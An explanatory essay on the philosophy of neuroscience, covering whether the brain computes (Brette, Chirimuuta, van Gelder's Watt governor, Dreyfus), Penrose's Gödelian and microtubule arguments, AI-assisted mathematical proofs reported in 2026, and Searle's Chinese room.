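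Engineers still choose a goal for the training, while nobody chose one for evolution. But on the mechanistic account, something can have a function without having been designed. Part of a brain can have the function of computing, just as a heart has the function of pumping blood.

Wang Xie (2026), in *大脑是不是一台计算机* ("Is the brain a computer?"), reports two respectful reviews of Brette's book. The philosopher Tim Crane wrote in the *Times Literary Supplement* that the book makes a powerful case that there is no reason to consider the brain literally a computer. In *Nature*, Àlex Gómez-Marín praised it for challenging rigid theories that hold neuroscience back and for defending the importance of theory in a field that often treats it as an accessory to experiments.

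Wang is more critical. He thinks Brette is attacking the computer of 1958, which had a program, a user and a clear boundary between hardware and software, and that today's AI is losing these features. The most powerful systems do things that nobody can fully explain, so working with them is less like writing instructions and more like interacting with something one only partly understands. He is right that trained networks have weakened the contrast between brains and computers, though these networks still run on chips with a clear boundary between hardware and software.

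Wang also doubts that Brette can offer an alternative. Brette wants neuroscientists to see the brain as a community of living things that organises itself as it develops. Wang replies that scientists could study such a community only by taking it apart and building models of it, and that it would then look like a machine again. This seems too pessimistic, since ecologists build models of forests without thinking of a forest as a machine.

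Brette's recent experiments are on single-celled organisms such as *Paramecium*, which has no neurons but swims away from harmful things and changes its behaviour with experience. This counts against the idea that such behaviour requires a network of neurons, but less against the idea that it requires computation, because chemical reactions inside the cell might do the computing.

### The computer as a simplification

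Mazviita Chirimuuta, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, is more concerned with how neuroscientists use the comparison. Early in her career, she tried to build computational models of cells in the visual system. Her 2024 book, *The Brain Abstracted*, is about how scientists simplify the brain to study it. *Mazviita Chirimuuta's The Brain Abstracted* (Burnston, 2024) calls the book a landmark in the philosophy of neuroscience. *Why the brain is not a computer* (Cooperrider, 2026) introduces an interview in which she discusses analogy, the use of mathematics and reductionism as simplifying strategies. Comparing the brain to a computer is one such analogy, and it lets researchers concentrate on spikes and treat blood flow, metabolism and cell repair as maintenance.

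Some simplification is unavoidable. The interview refers to a Jorge Luis Borges story in which an empire's mapmakers produce a useless map as large as the empire. In Chirimuuta's view, it is a mistake to treat a useful simplification as a fact about the brain. A researcher who leaves out metabolism to make a model manageable has not shown that metabolism is irrelevant to thinking. The mistake can have practical consequences. If the brain is literally a computer, it seems to follow that people could one day upload their minds to another computer, but that would not follow if the computer is only a convenient analogy.

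This is a good argument against concluding that the brain computes just because computational models of it succeed. But a simplified description can also be true. The map of the London Underground leaves out the streets and distorts the distances, but it shows the stations in the right order. For each model, we have to ask whether the brain really has the structure it describes. There is good evidence that the fly's compass does, because when experimenters moved the bump of activity, the fly turned as the model predicted. We have no comparable evidence for most of the brain, so Chirimuuta's warning fully applies there.

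Brette has a related objection to the vocabulary. The first computers were people, and we speak of a machine's "memory" only because people remember things. When neuroscientists say that the brain stores and retrieves memories as a computer does, they are explaining the mind with words that engineers borrowed from descriptions of the mind, and Brette says that this makes the comparison seem more natural than it is. Some followers of the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein go further and say that it is a mistake to speak of a brain remembering or deciding, because only a whole person or animal can do so. Colombo and Piccinini reply that we say both that people digest food and that their stomachs do, without confusing anyone. They are right about the grammar, but Brette's objection is still reasonable, because a familiar word like "memory" can make it look as if we have explained something when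 we have only named it.

This may matter little to engineers. In 2019, a group from the AI company DeepMind replied to a paper by Brette that criticised the idea of neural codes. According to Wang, they pointed out that AlphaGo, the company's Go-playing program, did not draw on any theory of neural codes. If so, Brette's criticism does not threaten artificial intelligence, but for the same reason AlphaGo's success is very little evidence of whether brains use codes.

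### The Watt governor

Some critics offer an alternative to computation. In 1995, the Australian philosopher Tim van Gelder suggested that the mind might be less like a computer than like a device that controls the speed of a steam engine. In the late eighteenth century, engineers needed to keep an engine turning at a steady speed when the pressure of the steam or the load on the engine changed. A computer could solve the problem with an algorithm like this:

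1. Measure the engine's speed.
2. Compare it with the desired speed.
3. If there is no difference, return to step 1.
4. If there is a difference, calculate how far to open or close the steam valve.
5. Move the valve by that amount and return to step 1.

James Watt solved it with a governor, a vertical spindle that the engine turns. Two arms with heavy balls on their ends hang from the spindle. When the engine speeds up, the spindle turns faster and the balls swing outwards and upwards. A linkage connects the arms to the steam valve, so as the arms rise, the valve closes and the engine slows. When the engine turns too slowly, the arms fall and the valve opens to let in more steam.

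An equation describes the movement of the arms:

θ″ = Ω² sin θ cos θ − (g/l) sin θ − rθ′

Here θ is the angle between each arm and the spindle, θ′ is how fast the angle is changing, and θ″ is how fast that rate is changing. Ω is the speed of the spindle, l the length of the arms, g the acceleration due to gravity and r the friction. The first term on the right represents the spin throwing the arms outwards, the second gravity pulling them down, and the third friction slowing their movement. If the spindle turns steadily, the arms settle where the first two terms cancel, at cos θ = g/(lΩ²).

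Suppose the arms are half a metre long. At 60 turns a minute, they settle at about 60° from the spindle. If the engine speeds up by 10%, they rise to about 66°, and if it slows by 10%, they fall to about 52°. The arms and the engine's speed affect each other continuously, with no separate steps in which the governor measures the speed, compares it with anything or works out a correction.

Van Gelder argued that the governor does not compute, and that the angle of its arms does not even represent the speed. While the speed is changing, the angle lags behind it, and the two constantly affect each other. He thought "representation" was too simple a word for this relationship. If brains, bodies and surroundings interact in the same way, we should explain the mind with equations like the one above rather than algorithms.

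William Bechtel replied that the angle does represent the speed, because the valve uses it as a stand-in. The test used for the fly's compass seems to support him. If we lift the arms by hand, the valve closes and the engine slows, which is the right response to an engine running too fast. This is awkward for anyone who thinks that a steam governor obviously doesn't compute but that the experiment shows the fly does.

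The governor and the fly's compass differ, however, in how closely they depend on what they represent. Piccinini says that neural representations match something in the outside world, have a causal connection to it and can guide behaviour, but can also occur when that thing is absent. The governor's arms begin to fall as soon as the spindle slows, whereas the fly's compass keeps its reading when the fly can no longer see any landmarks. The two may therefore lie on a scale, and the brain's memories and plans would be further along it than either, because they can concern things that are far away or do not exist.

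Even if the governor does not compute, we can't infer this from its equation. Colombo and Piccinini point out that digital computers also change over time in ways that depend on their current states, so physicists can describe them with equations too. The 1984 version of John Hopfield's model of memory, a standard example in computational neuroscience, consists of differential equations, which describe how quantities change. The theory of the fly's compass belongs to the same tradition. A dynamical system can also compute, so van Gelder needs a further argument that the brain is like the governor rather than like one of these systems.

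Brette distinguishes an algorithm, which is a sequence of elementary operations, from a model, which may simply state laws that physical quantities obey. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley's 1952 equations describe how a neuron produces a spike. A computer solves them in small steps, but the neuron does not go through those steps, just as the planets do not go through the steps a computer uses to calculate their orbits. Brette is right about this, but it counts against the computation claim only if all computation is algorithmic. An analog computer doesn't go through a list of steps either, and Piccinini says the same of many neural networks that compute.

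The neuroscientist Dean Buonomano, who also emphasises time, argues that the brain's activity unfolds in real time, whereas we can pause a digital computer without affecting its computation. Pausing would not affect a laptop working out 23 × 68, but it would affect a computer that is landing an aeroplane. Like Miłkowski, Piccinini replies that only the mathematical description leaves out how long each step takes. He adds that a differential equation also leaves out the timescale until someone specifies whether its unit of time is seconds or years.

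### Skill, background and the body

The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus began criticising artificial intelligence in the 1960s, when most researchers were trying to program computers with explicit rules. One of his examples was the way people in a lift shuffle around until they are an appropriate distance apart. They move when they feel too close, and do not seem to consult a rule about the right distance.

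A programmer who tried to write a rule for how far apart people should stand in a lift would have to account for how full the lift is, whether the people know each other and whether one of them is carrying something hot. Each of these factors would need its own rule, and further rules would have to specify when that rule applied. Dreyfus thought this would never end, because people understand situations against a background of common sense and bodily skill that is not itself a set of rules. He drew on the philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty's account of perception and on the neuroscientist Walter Freeman's models of the brain as a network whose activity settles into stable patterns.

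Colombo and Piccinini reply that Dreyfus's argument applies to Fodor's language of thought and not to computation in general. The stable patterns in a network can be representations of another kind, and the process by which the network reaches them can be a computation. Someone in a lift might settle at a comfortable distance from the other people somewhat as the activity in a fly's compass settles into a single bump, without using any sentence about distance. Dreyfus cannot easily reject this answer, because he uses Freeman's models himself.

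Dreyfus was probably right that skill does not consist in following explicit rules, since attempts to write down common sense as rules made disappointing progress. But this does not show that a computing system cannot have skill. Networks that learn from examples have since acquired a good deal of common sense, although nobody gave them the rules.

Dreyfus's work is one source of a wider movement called embodied cognition, whose supporters hold that thinking depends on the body and its surroundings as well as the brain. For example, a fielder could in principle calculate where a high ball will land from its speed, its angle and the wind. It is much easier to watch the ball while running and adjust speed so that the angle of gaze stays constant. The fielder's own movement then replaces much of the calculation.

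The fielder's short cut simplifies the computation but doesn't remove it, because the brain still has to detect changes in the angle and turn them into changes of speed. Colombo and Piccinini suggest that such short cuts may help explain how the brain computes quickly enough, since many of the calculations that psychologists have proposed would take unrealistically long. They also point out that a computer can have a body, and that its outputs can affect its surroundings and so determine its next inputs, as in any robot. Piccinini adds that neurons in a dish, with no body, still show many of their usual processes.

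A more radical version of the view does exclude computation. The psychologist James Gibson held that animals perceive directly what their surroundings allow them to do. On his account, we simply see that we can climb a step, without working out its height and comparing it with the length of our legs. This describes the experience well, but it does not explain how interactions among many neurons turn the light reaching the eye into the right movement of the leg. Computational models are at least attempts to explain this. Those that treat perception as active prediction, used to control a moving body, also incorporate some of Gibson's ideas.

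Most of these arguments therefore add to the computation claim without ruling it out. Piccinini accepts this, because he claims only that computation is a necessary and important part of explaining most thinking and behaviour. But he admits, following a suggestion by the philosopher Mark Sprevak, that if the body, the surroundings and the brain's chemistry turned out to explain nearly everything about thinking and behaviour, the claim that the brain computes might still be true but would no longer be very interesting.

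### Two definitions of "computer"

In 2022, Blake Richards and Timothy Lillicrap, who work on both brains and artificial networks, argued that the dispute was useless. (Lillicrap had been among the DeepMind researchers who replied to Brette three years earlier.) As Wang explains, they think the two sides define "computer" differently. Computer scientists use the word for any physical system that could in principle compute every computable function, and they say the brain literally meets that definition. Most other people mean a manufactured machine that takes inputs and processes them one step at a time, which the brain obviously is not.

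Their argument explains much of the dispute. People who object that the brain has no processor, clock or programmer are arguing that it doesn't meet the second definition, and few supporters of the computational theory ever claimed that it did.

But the first definition does not capture the computation claim either. A person with enough time and paper could follow any algorithm, and in that sense people are computers. Brette calls this sense trivial, because it applies to an educated adult but not to a cat or a young child. We also learn nothing from it about what the adult's neurons do when the adult recognises a face. A fly could never follow arbitrary instructions, yet the evidence that its brain computes is better than the evidence for almost any part of the human brain.

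Brette also objects to the words "in principle". A network of neurons could in principle compute anything if someone rewired it, but so could the pile of transistors. We want to know whether the brain computes as it is actually wired and, if so, what it computes. An abstract on World Wide, a website that lists scientific talks, similarly suggests asking how computation helps to explain what the brain does, instead of whether the brain is a computer. A computational model of the weather only predicts it, but a computational model of the brain may also describe the process by which the brain produces behaviour.

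Brette asks what it adds to say that the brain "computes" the position of a sound, rather than that people can hear where it comes from. A good answer has to name the signals, such as spikes from the two ears, say what the brain does with the difference between their arrival times, and show that changing the difference changes where the person hears the sound. A definition of "computer" cannot supply that answer, or settle whether the brain's rules depend on its chemistry, as Milinkovic and Aru's slogan suggests. To find out whether they do, researchers would have to change a circuit's chemistry while keeping the rate and timing of its spikes the same, and see whether the animal behaved differently.

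## Could the brain do something that no computer can?

Searle denied that the brain computes but assumed that a computer could simulate one. A smaller group of critics rejects this assumption too, holding that people can do things no digital computer could reproduce, whatever its speed or memory. The best known is the British mathematician and physicist Roger Penrose, who developed an argument that the Oxford philosopher John Lucas published in 1961. Penrose set it out in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), and looked for a physical process in the brain that could do what computers cannot.

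Penrose uses the word "computation" narrowly, to mean the action of a Turing machine, according to the London Review of Books' review of his book *Shadows of the Mind*. If he is right, a digital computer could not reproduce everything the brain does that matters for behaviour, though the brain might still compute in a wider sense, by following a rule that no Turing machine could follow.

### The physical Church–Turing thesis

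The ordinary Church–Turing thesis does not answer the question, because it concerns only what a person can calculate by following exact instructions. The physical Church–Turing thesis is the broader claim that a Turing machine can simulate any physical process to any desired accuracy, including processes in stars, chemical reactions and brains. These processes need not work by instructions that a person could carry out, so one of them could violate the physical thesis without affecting the ordinary one.

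The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two versions of the physical thesis. The bold version is about every physical process, while the modest version is about the functions that a usable device can compute. A device counts as usable if we can build it, say beforehand which function it should compute, choose its input, read its output without error, and repeat the run. It must also not break down before it finishes.

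Suppose we watch a radioactive sample forever and write 1 for every second in which an atom decays and 0 for every other second. If decay is truly random, the chance that any Turing machine would print the same endless sequence is zero, because there are far more sequences than machines. This counts against some bold versions of the thesis, but the sample does not solve any problem for us. If brains use randomness, engineers could connect a computer to a similar sample. The computer would not make the same random choices as a particular brain, but its behavior could follow the same general pattern, which is all the simulation claim requires.

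Hypercomputation means computing a function that no Turing machine can compute. One imaginary hypercomputer takes one second for its first step, half a second for its second, a quarter of a second for its third, and so on, completing infinitely many steps in two seconds. A machine might achieve this by repeatedly building a smaller, faster copy of itself, but the copies could not shrink below the size of atoms. General relativity allows another design, in which an observer near a huge rotating black hole receives the result of an endless computation within a finite time, but the computer would need unlimited matter and would almost certainly break down.

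In 1980, the British logician Robin Gandy argued that a machine made of discrete parts can compute only what a Turing machine can, provided there are limits on how small and how fast the parts can be. His argument doesn't cover continuous processes, which may include those in the brain. According to the encyclopedia, the modest version of the thesis is plausible because nobody has shown how to build a reliable hypercomputer. Penrose's argument challenges even this version, because a mathematician with the ability he describes would be a usable hypercomputer. We could choose her questions, read her answers and ask her again.

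### A program that defeats any checker

The argument depends on a fact about computer programs. Some programs stop and others run forever, and it can be very hard to tell which a given program will do. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed, provides an example. In 2002, the American mathematician Jeffrey Lagarias showed that it is true if and only if every whole number n passes the following test. We add up the numbers that divide n exactly, including 1 and n, and the total must not be greater than

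H + eᴴ ln H, where H = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n.

For n = 12, the divisors 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 12 add up to 28, and the limit is about 28.32, so 12 only just passes. We could write a program that tests each whole number in turn, starting from 1, and stops at the first failure. It will run forever if the Riemann hypothesis is true, but we could never learn that it will run forever by watching it.

We might hope for a better program, Checker, that examines any other program and prints either "stops" or "never stops". No such program can always be right. To defeat it, we write a program called Contrary, which works as follows:

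1. Take the text of any program, P, as input.
2. Use Checker to find out whether P would stop if its input were its own text.
3. If Checker prints "never stops", stop.
4. If Checker prints "stops", or never prints anything, go on forever.

We then give Contrary its own text as input.

| Checker's answer about Contrary | What Contrary does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "Never stops" | Stops | Checker is wrong |
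| "Stops" | Runs forever | Checker is wrong |
| No answer | Runs forever | Checker misses the truth |

We have assumed nothing about how Checker works, so every possible checker fails on the Contrary we build from it. Improving Checker doesn't help, because the improved version has its own Contrary. Turing proved essentially this in 1936, in a result now called the halting problem. Lucas used a closely related result, the incompleteness theorem that the Austrian logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. Gödel proved that any consistent set of axioms and rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statement about numbers unproved.

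### The premise about human insight

Nothing in the proof mentions people. To get a conclusion about minds, Lucas and Penrose add that a human mathematician can see something that the program misses. In terms of the halting problem, the argument goes as follows:

1. Suppose that a mathematician's ability to establish that programs never stop is the work of some program, M.
2. The mathematician's methods are reliable, so M never says that a program runs forever when it in fact stops.
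3. If we build Contrary from M, it must run forever on its own text, and M cannot establish that it does.
4. The mathematician can follow this reasoning, and so can establish that Contrary runs forever.
5. The mathematician can therefore establish something that M cannot, which contradicts the first step.

M could be any program at all, so Penrose concludes that no program can capture what mathematicians do.

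The weak point is step 4. The proof about Contrary shows only that *if* M is reliable, Contrary runs forever. M may be able to prove that too. To do better than M, the mathematician has to conclude outright that Contrary runs forever, which requires knowing both that M is reliable and that M is the program behind her own thinking. Penrose thought we could hardly deny that our methods are reliable, since we accept theorems because those methods produced them. He and his critics disagree mainly about whether this entitles a mathematician to that conclusion.

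### Whether mathematicians can know that they are consistent

Turing had already considered such an objection in his 1950 paper. He accepted that any given machine must fail on some question, but replied that people often give wrong answers too, and that someone who outdoes one machine has not outdone all machines at once. Even excellent mathematicians have been wrong about whether their own methods were reliable. In 1902, the German logician Gottlob Frege was about to publish the second volume of a work deriving arithmetic from what he took to be laws of logic when Bertrand Russell wrote to him that the laws contradicted one another.

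Penrose answered that mathematicians can find and correct their mistakes, and that his argument concerns the standard they aim at, not the mistakes themselves. This may support an argument about ideal mathematics, but it weakens the case against the simulation claim, which only requires a computer to behave like an actual, fallible mathematician. The halting problem does not rule out a program that makes human mistakes and corrects some of them.

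Putnam made the most influential reply in 1960. He pointed out that we can usually prove only that M's Gödel sentence is true if M is consistent. If M is an enormously complicated program, nobody may be able to tell whether it is consistent, and Gödel also proved that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. The British philosopher C. H. Whiteley gave a simple illustration with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence." The rest of us can see that it is true and say so, but Lucas cannot assert it without contradicting himself. This doesn't show that our minds work differently from his, since each of us has a similar sentence.

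Penrose thought it very unlikely that our mathematics came from a program too complicated for us to recognise as reliable. He argued that natural selection could hardly have produced such a program, because our ancestors had no use for advanced mathematics. He added that if robots acquired their mathematics by learning, we could at least know the rules by which they learned. Neither reply is convincing. Evolution could have produced general abilities to reason, talk and learn that people later used for mathematics, just as they used their fingers to play the piano. And engineers know exactly how they train a neural network, but they can't tell from this whether everything the trained network concludes is true.

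Penrose's 1994 book contains a second argument, which Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, considers newer and more interesting than the first. Here the mathematician supposes that she is M, without having to check M. She is sure that her methods are reliable, so on this supposition M is reliable too, and so is M with the supposition added. She can then conclude that the Contrary built from this enlarged program runs forever. She has used only M and the supposition to reach this conclusion, yet the enlarged program cannot establish it. Penrose infers that she is not M.

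The second argument avoids the objection that nobody could check such a complicated program. Chalmers replies that the contradiction comes from her certainty that she is reliable. Under fairly weak assumptions, anyone who is certain of their own reliability and can reason about their own beliefs will reach a contradiction, even without supposing anything about which program they are. So the supposition that she is M does not cause the contradiction, and she can still suppose it if she gives up her certainty.

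Penrose presented the argument as a conversation between a human, Albert Imperator, and an advanced robot. Moravec (1995), in *Roger Penrose's Gravitonic Brains*, describes this dialogue as a summary of the 200 pages around it. The robot is certain that everything it regards as proved is correct, and the human uses this certainty to lead it into a contradiction. A robot that was merely confident in its methods, as most human mathematicians are, would avoid the contradiction.

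In *Penrose's Gödelian argument*, Feferman praised the exposition in Penrose's books but criticised the argument, as most logicians have. Gödel himself concluded more cautiously in 1951 that either the human mind infinitely surpasses any finite machine, or there are mathematical problems that the mind can never solve. He hoped for the first, but his theorem does not rule out the second.

Penrose's argument also has to idealise its mathematician by giving her unlimited time and memory. A real mathematician answers only a finite number of questions in her lifetime, and for any finite list of answers, some program prints that list. Penrose can fairly say that such a program would not explain how she found her answers. But the simulation claim is about behaviour, and no record of a person's behaviour, however long, could prove that a computer couldn't produce it.

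### Neural networks with infinitely precise weights

Even if the logical argument fails, the brain might still contain a process that a Turing machine cannot simulate. One suggestion comes from the theory of neural networks. In the 1990s, Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag showed that a network with a finite number of units can compute things that no Turing machine can, if its connection weights can be any real numbers. All the extra power comes from the weights, since the units are ordinary.

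A real number has infinitely many digits, so a single weight can hold the answers to infinitely many questions. We could number all possible programs and choose a weight whose binary digits are 1 for each program that stops and 0 for each that does not. Suppose the first four digits are 1011, which is 0.6875 in decimal if the rest are 0. The network reads them by doubling the number repeatedly. The first doubling gives 1.375, so the first digit is 1. The network removes the 1 and doubles what is left to get 0.75, so the second digit is 0. Doubling again gives 1.5, so the third is 1, and doubling the remaining 0.5 gives 1, so the fourth is 1. With the right weight and enough time, the network could determine whether any given program stops.

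But each doubling also doubles any error. If the weight is off by one part in a million, the error after 20 doublings is 2²⁰ parts in a million, or slightly more than 1, and the digits become meaningless. Reading a thousand digits would require a weight accurate to about one part in 10³⁰¹. If the weight were represented by a length equal to the width of a human brain, the error allowed would be far smaller than the Planck length, the scale at which physicists expect ordinary ideas of distance to fail. Measuring that length to the Planck scale would give only about 113 binary digits.

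In 1998, Wolfgang Maass and Pekka Orponen proved that a network with a fixed number of units and even a small amount of realistic noise can reliably do no more than a finite-state automaton, which can do less than a Turing machine. Real neurons are very noisy. For instance, many synapses often fail to release any neurotransmitter when a spike arrives.

The Stanford Encyclopedia adds that an engineer building the noiseless network would first have to find the right weight, which no Turing machine can calculate. A brain might have an uncomputable weight by chance, since almost every real number is uncomputable. But its digits would then be random 0s and 1s, with no more connection to the halting problem than the record of radioactive decay has. Siegelmann and Sontag's result shows how much power infinite precision would give a network, but gives no reason to think that brains have any of that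 power.

### What quantum computers can compute

Other proposals appeal to quantum mechanics. A bit is either 0 or 1, but a qubit, its quantum counterpart, can be in a superposition of both. We describe one qubit with two numbers, called amplitudes, which determine the probability of measuring 0 or 1. Two qubits need four amplitudes, three need eight, and n qubits need 2ⁿ. A quantum computation changes the amplitudes so that those of the wrong answers tend to cancel out and those of the right answers reinforce one another. In 1994, the mathematician Peter Shor found a way to use this to factorise large numbers much faster than any method then known for ordinary computers.

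Quantum computers still compute nothing that a Turing machine cannot. A Turing machine can store the amplitudes to any desired accuracy, apply the rule for each step, and work out the probability of each result. The difficulty is practical, since 300 qubits would have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ amplitudes, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. An ordinary computer can save memory by calculating the contributions to a result one at a time and adding them up. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) mentions the general result that an ordinary computer with a reasonable amount of memory can solve any problem that a quantum computer can solve in a reasonable time, though the ordinary computer may take unreasonably long.

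A computer could thus still simulate a brain that worked like a quantum computer, though this might take a great deal of computation. The physicist Tien Kieu, however, has proposed a quantum device that would solve problems no Turing machine can. It would settle into its state of lowest energy, which would encode the answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports the objections that the device would need infinite precision and that nobody could tell in general when it had reached the right state.

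Penrose understood that ordinary quantum mechanics would not give the brain an ability that no computer has. The AI pioneer John McCarthy summarized the two books as arguing that nobody can understand natural minds or build artificial ones without new physics (McCarthy (1995), in *Awareness and Understanding in Computer Programs*). Penrose allowed that people could build a device that used this new physics.

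### Microtubules and collapse

The new physics concerns how superpositions end. In Penrose's theory, an object in a superposition of two positions produces a superposition of two gravitational fields, which is unstable and collapses after a time of roughly

τ ≈ ħ/E

where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π, and E measures how different the two arrangements of mass are. An electron could stay in a superposition almost indefinitely, whereas a football would collapse almost at once. In standard quantum mechanics, the result of a measurement is random. Penrose suggested that, in the brain, the result of a collapse may be neither random nor computable, and that mathematical insight depends on it.

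Stuart Hameroff, an American anaesthetist, suggested that this might happen in microtubules, hollow tubes of protein about 25 nanometres wide that help to give cells their shape and carry materials along axons. In the mid-1990s, he and Penrose proposed that the proteins in the tubes enter superpositions, and that cells coordinate their collapse. They called the theory orchestrated objective reduction. For a collapse after 25 thousandths of a second, which would match a common rhythm of brain activity, the formula gives an E of about 4 × 10⁻³³ joules. Although this energy is minute, they estimated that reaching it would take billions of protein units acting together.

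Superpositions are fragile because collisions and electrical forces quickly entangle an object with its surroundings, a process known as decoherence. In 2000, the physicist Max Tegmark calculated how long superpositions could last in the warm, wet brain. He got about 10⁻¹³ seconds for a microtubule and about 10⁻²⁰ seconds for a neuron in a superposition of firing and not firing. Neural processes take between a thousandth and a tenth of a second, at least ten billion times longer than his estimate for the microtubule.

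Hameroff replied in 2002, with Scott Hagan and Jack Tuszyński, that Tegmark had tested a different theory. Tegmark had assumed that the two positions in the superposition were 24 nanometres apart, whereas in their theory the distance is smaller than an atom, and a superposition with a smaller separation takes longer to decohere. With this and other corrections, they calculated a decoherence time of 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds. That is still at least ten times too short, but they argued that layers of ordered water and gel around the tubes could protect the superposition for long enough. The reply shows that Tegmark's figure depends on his assumptions, but it doesn't establish that brains provide this protection.

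Some later experiments have found unusual effects in microtubules. In 2023, a group at Princeton reported that energy from ultraviolet light travels about 6.6 nanometres through a microtubule, further than they had expected, and that anaesthetics shorten this distance. In 2024, Nathan Babcock and colleagues reported signs of superradiance, a quantum effect in which many molecules emit light together. The experimenters produced these effects by shining light on the microtubules, and the effects last far less than a thousandth of a second.

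An experiment on rats, also in 2024, bears more directly on consciousness. Michael Wiest's group at Wellesley College gave rats a drug that stabilises microtubules, and then an anaesthetic gas. The rats took about 69 seconds longer than usual to lose consciousness, measured by when they could no longer turn themselves upright. If the result holds up, microtubules may be involved in how anaesthetics work. But stabilising them could also affect neurons in ordinary ways, for example by changing how materials move along the axon.

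Physicists have also tested the theory of collapse. Some versions predict that collapsing particles give off faint radiation. Physicists looked for it beneath the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy and did not find the predicted amount. Their results, published in 2021, ruled out the simplest version of the theory. In a further analysis the next year, researchers concluded that this also makes the simplest version of the microtubule theory very implausible. Versions in which collapse produces less radiation, or none, are still possible.

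None of this work tests whether the collapse of superpositions in microtubules has uncomputable results, which is the part of the theory that matters most here. Unless it does, a computer could simulate the superpositions, even if they lasted long enough and affected when neurons fired. It is hard to see how an experiment could establish that the results are uncomputable, because any finite series of results is consistent with some computable rule. The main reason to believe they are is the logical argument, so if that argument fails, the microtubule theory cannot support critics of the simulation claim.

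### The mathematical proofs of 2026

Penrose's view also appealed to people who did not follow the logic, because original mathematics seems to require an insight that no set of rules could provide. The Riemann hypothesis was a natural example. The mathematician Terence Tao said in March 2026 that people prize such problems partly because solving them seems to require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between existing areas (quoted in Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*).

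Later that year, an unreleased research version of Claude, a language model from the AI company Anthropic, tried and failed to prove the hypothesis, which says that certain points at which a function equals zero all lie on one line. Anthropic reported that Claude had nevertheless proved that at least 67.2% of these points lie on the line, up from the previously proven minimum of 41.6%.

On November 20, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a full proof that he had found with Claude. According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, Alpöge chose the general approach and steered Claude towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Claude then supplied key steps, some of which he did not yet fully understand. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument.

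The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof a day later. Volunteers confirmed that the code proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several independently written programs checked the proof. Two of these programs have been proved never to accept an invalid proof. But that guarantee holds only if set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, is consistent, which is the same kind of condition Putnam pointed out in 1960.

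Three days later, Anthropic released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture that the computer scientist Leslie Valiant made in 1979. It concerns two ways of combining the numbers in a square table. For a table with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. In larger tables, both involve a huge number of products, more than six billion for a 13 × 13 table. There are short cuts for the determinant, but Valiant conjectured that there are none for the permanent. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains the result: for an n × n table, the number of additions and multiplications must grow at least as fast as

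2^(c(log n)^(4/3))

for some constant c greater than 0, which eventually exceeds any fixed power of n.

A person helped to steer the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but Anthropic credits an internal research version of Claude with discovering this one, according to NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*. OpenAI released a proof with a slightly weaker bound later the same day. In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) notes that both proofs end with diagonalization, which he calls the oldest trick in the book. Contrary uses the same trick, because we design it to disagree with Checker about itself. AI models have found a new use for the kind of reasoning that Lucas and Penrose thought would always let people outdo machines.

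These proofs do not refute the logical argument. If a theorem has a proof in Lean, a simple program could in principle find that proof by generating every possible text in order of length and checking each one. Penrose never denied this. His argument concerns truths that a given system cannot prove at all. The Riemann hypothesis turned out to be provable in Lean, but Claude, like every program, has its own Contrary.

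The proofs weaken the argument that deep mathematics requires a process computers lack. Claude runs on digital chips, so a Turing machine could do everything Claude did to find them. The hypothesis also implies that the program testing Lagarias's inequality never stops, and Penrose thought no program could fully capture the ability to establish facts of that kind. If human mathematicians have a non-computable form of insight, it evidently isn't needed to solve problems they had failed to solve for 47 and 167 years, although Claude had some human guidance on the older one.

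Claude learned from texts that human mathematicians wrote, so it could be said to have borrowed its insight from them. This is a fair point about where its abilities came from, and it applies best to work that mostly reproduced human reasoning. For example, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes a computer-checked version of a theorem for which a human proof had existed since 1995. But no text contained a proof of VP ≠ VNP, and Claude got from what it had learned to the new proof by computation alone.

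AI models still fail at most of the hard problems that people give them. In October, OpenAI released solutions to 372 open problems, but the blog Computational Complexity reports that these were under 10% of the problems OpenAI's model had tried. P versus NP, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve, remains open, and the blog's co-author Lance Fortnow doesn't expect AI to settle it soon (Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026)). These failures are not evidence for non-computable insight either, since human mathematicians have not solved P versus NP, and a computer can fail at a problem because the search is too long.

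## Would a computer that simulated a brain have a mind?

If a Turing machine could simulate everything the brain does, a computer could in principle respond to everything as a particular person would. Whether it would understand what it said, or feel anything, is a separate question. According to the sufficiency claim, it would, because carrying out the right computation is enough to have a mind, but John Searle argued that it would not.

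### The Chinese room

*Minds, brains, and programs* (Searle, 1980) responded to work by Roger Schank's group at Yale on programs that answered questions about simple stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant, it arrives burnt, and he storms out without paying. Most people conclude that he did not eat it, although nothing in the story states this. Schank's programs could give the same answer because they contained general information about restaurants. Some enthusiasts concluded that the programs literally understood the stories.

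Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with several batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. The rules specify which characters to pass out in response to which others, and they identify the characters only by their shapes. Unknown to him, the people outside call one batch a story, another batch questions, and the characters he passes out answers. The answers become as good as a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. His argument has three steps:

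1. A program is a set of rules for handling symbols by their form.
2. A person can follow any such rules without understanding what the symbols mean.
3. Therefore, following the rules is not enough for understanding.

Searle argued that the program lacks intentionality, the property of being about something, as a belief can be about the weather. His 1980 paper concerns understanding, and he made consciousness his main focus only in later work.

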